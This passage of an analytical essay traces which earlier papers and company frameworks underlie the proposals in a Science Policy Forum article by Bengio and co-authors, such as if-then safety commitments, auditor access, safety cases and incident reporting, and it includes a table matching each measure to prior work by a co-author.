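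The list and the tests existed before the preprint. For the "red-line capabilities" that would trigger a commitment, Bengio and colleagues cite *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and others published in May 2023. That paper argued that companies should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results when deciding whether to train or release them. Bengio co-wrote it, so the Science paper repeated an idea he had already helped develop.

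Companies had also begun to make these promises. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, a month before the preprint, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, the same month *Science* published the paper. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists all three in its references.

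None of the three companies put the phrase "if-then" in its title. By February 2026 the phrase had appeared in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw listed "'if-then' safety commitments" among practical ways to prevent serious failures. The Science paper may have helped spread the phrase by using it in a widely read journal, but other writers used it too.

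The paper contributes more by asking regulators to use the best of these promises when setting standards for every company. That would stop a careless company from gaining an advantage by promising less than its rivals. According to the 2026 edition, most efforts to manage risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal duties.

For each measure in the table, the Science paper also cites earlier work that at least one of its co-authors helped write.

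| Measure | Earlier work cited | Co-author involved |
|---|---|---|
| Red-line capabilities for if-then commitments | Paper on testing for extreme risks, May 2023 | Bengio |
| Bodies that can support international agreements | Paper on international institutions, July 2023 | Bengio, Hadfield |
| Strictest scrutiny for frontier systems | Paper on frontier AI regulation, July 2023 | Hadfield |
| White-box access for auditors | Paper on the limits of black-box audits, January 2024 | Krueger |
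| Safety cases for advanced AI | Paper on how to justify an AI system's safety, March 2024 | Krueger |
| Incident reports, registration and monitoring | Paper on responsible reporting, April 2024 | Hadfield |

The four-page article is therefore partly a digest of longer proposals that its authors had already made elsewhere. This is normal for a Policy Forum, and readers can find in the longer versions the details that the article had no room for. But these references show more about where a proposal came from than about whether outsiders had tested it. Safety cases are a partial exception, because the paper also cites a 2004 engineering article and official guidance from older industries that had used safety cases for years.

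The paper cites no source for its proposal for legal rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a set capability. This may be the paper's most original measure, though the missing citation is weak evidence of that. The proposal closely resembles an if-then commitment in which a legislature, instead of a company, decides in advance what will happen.
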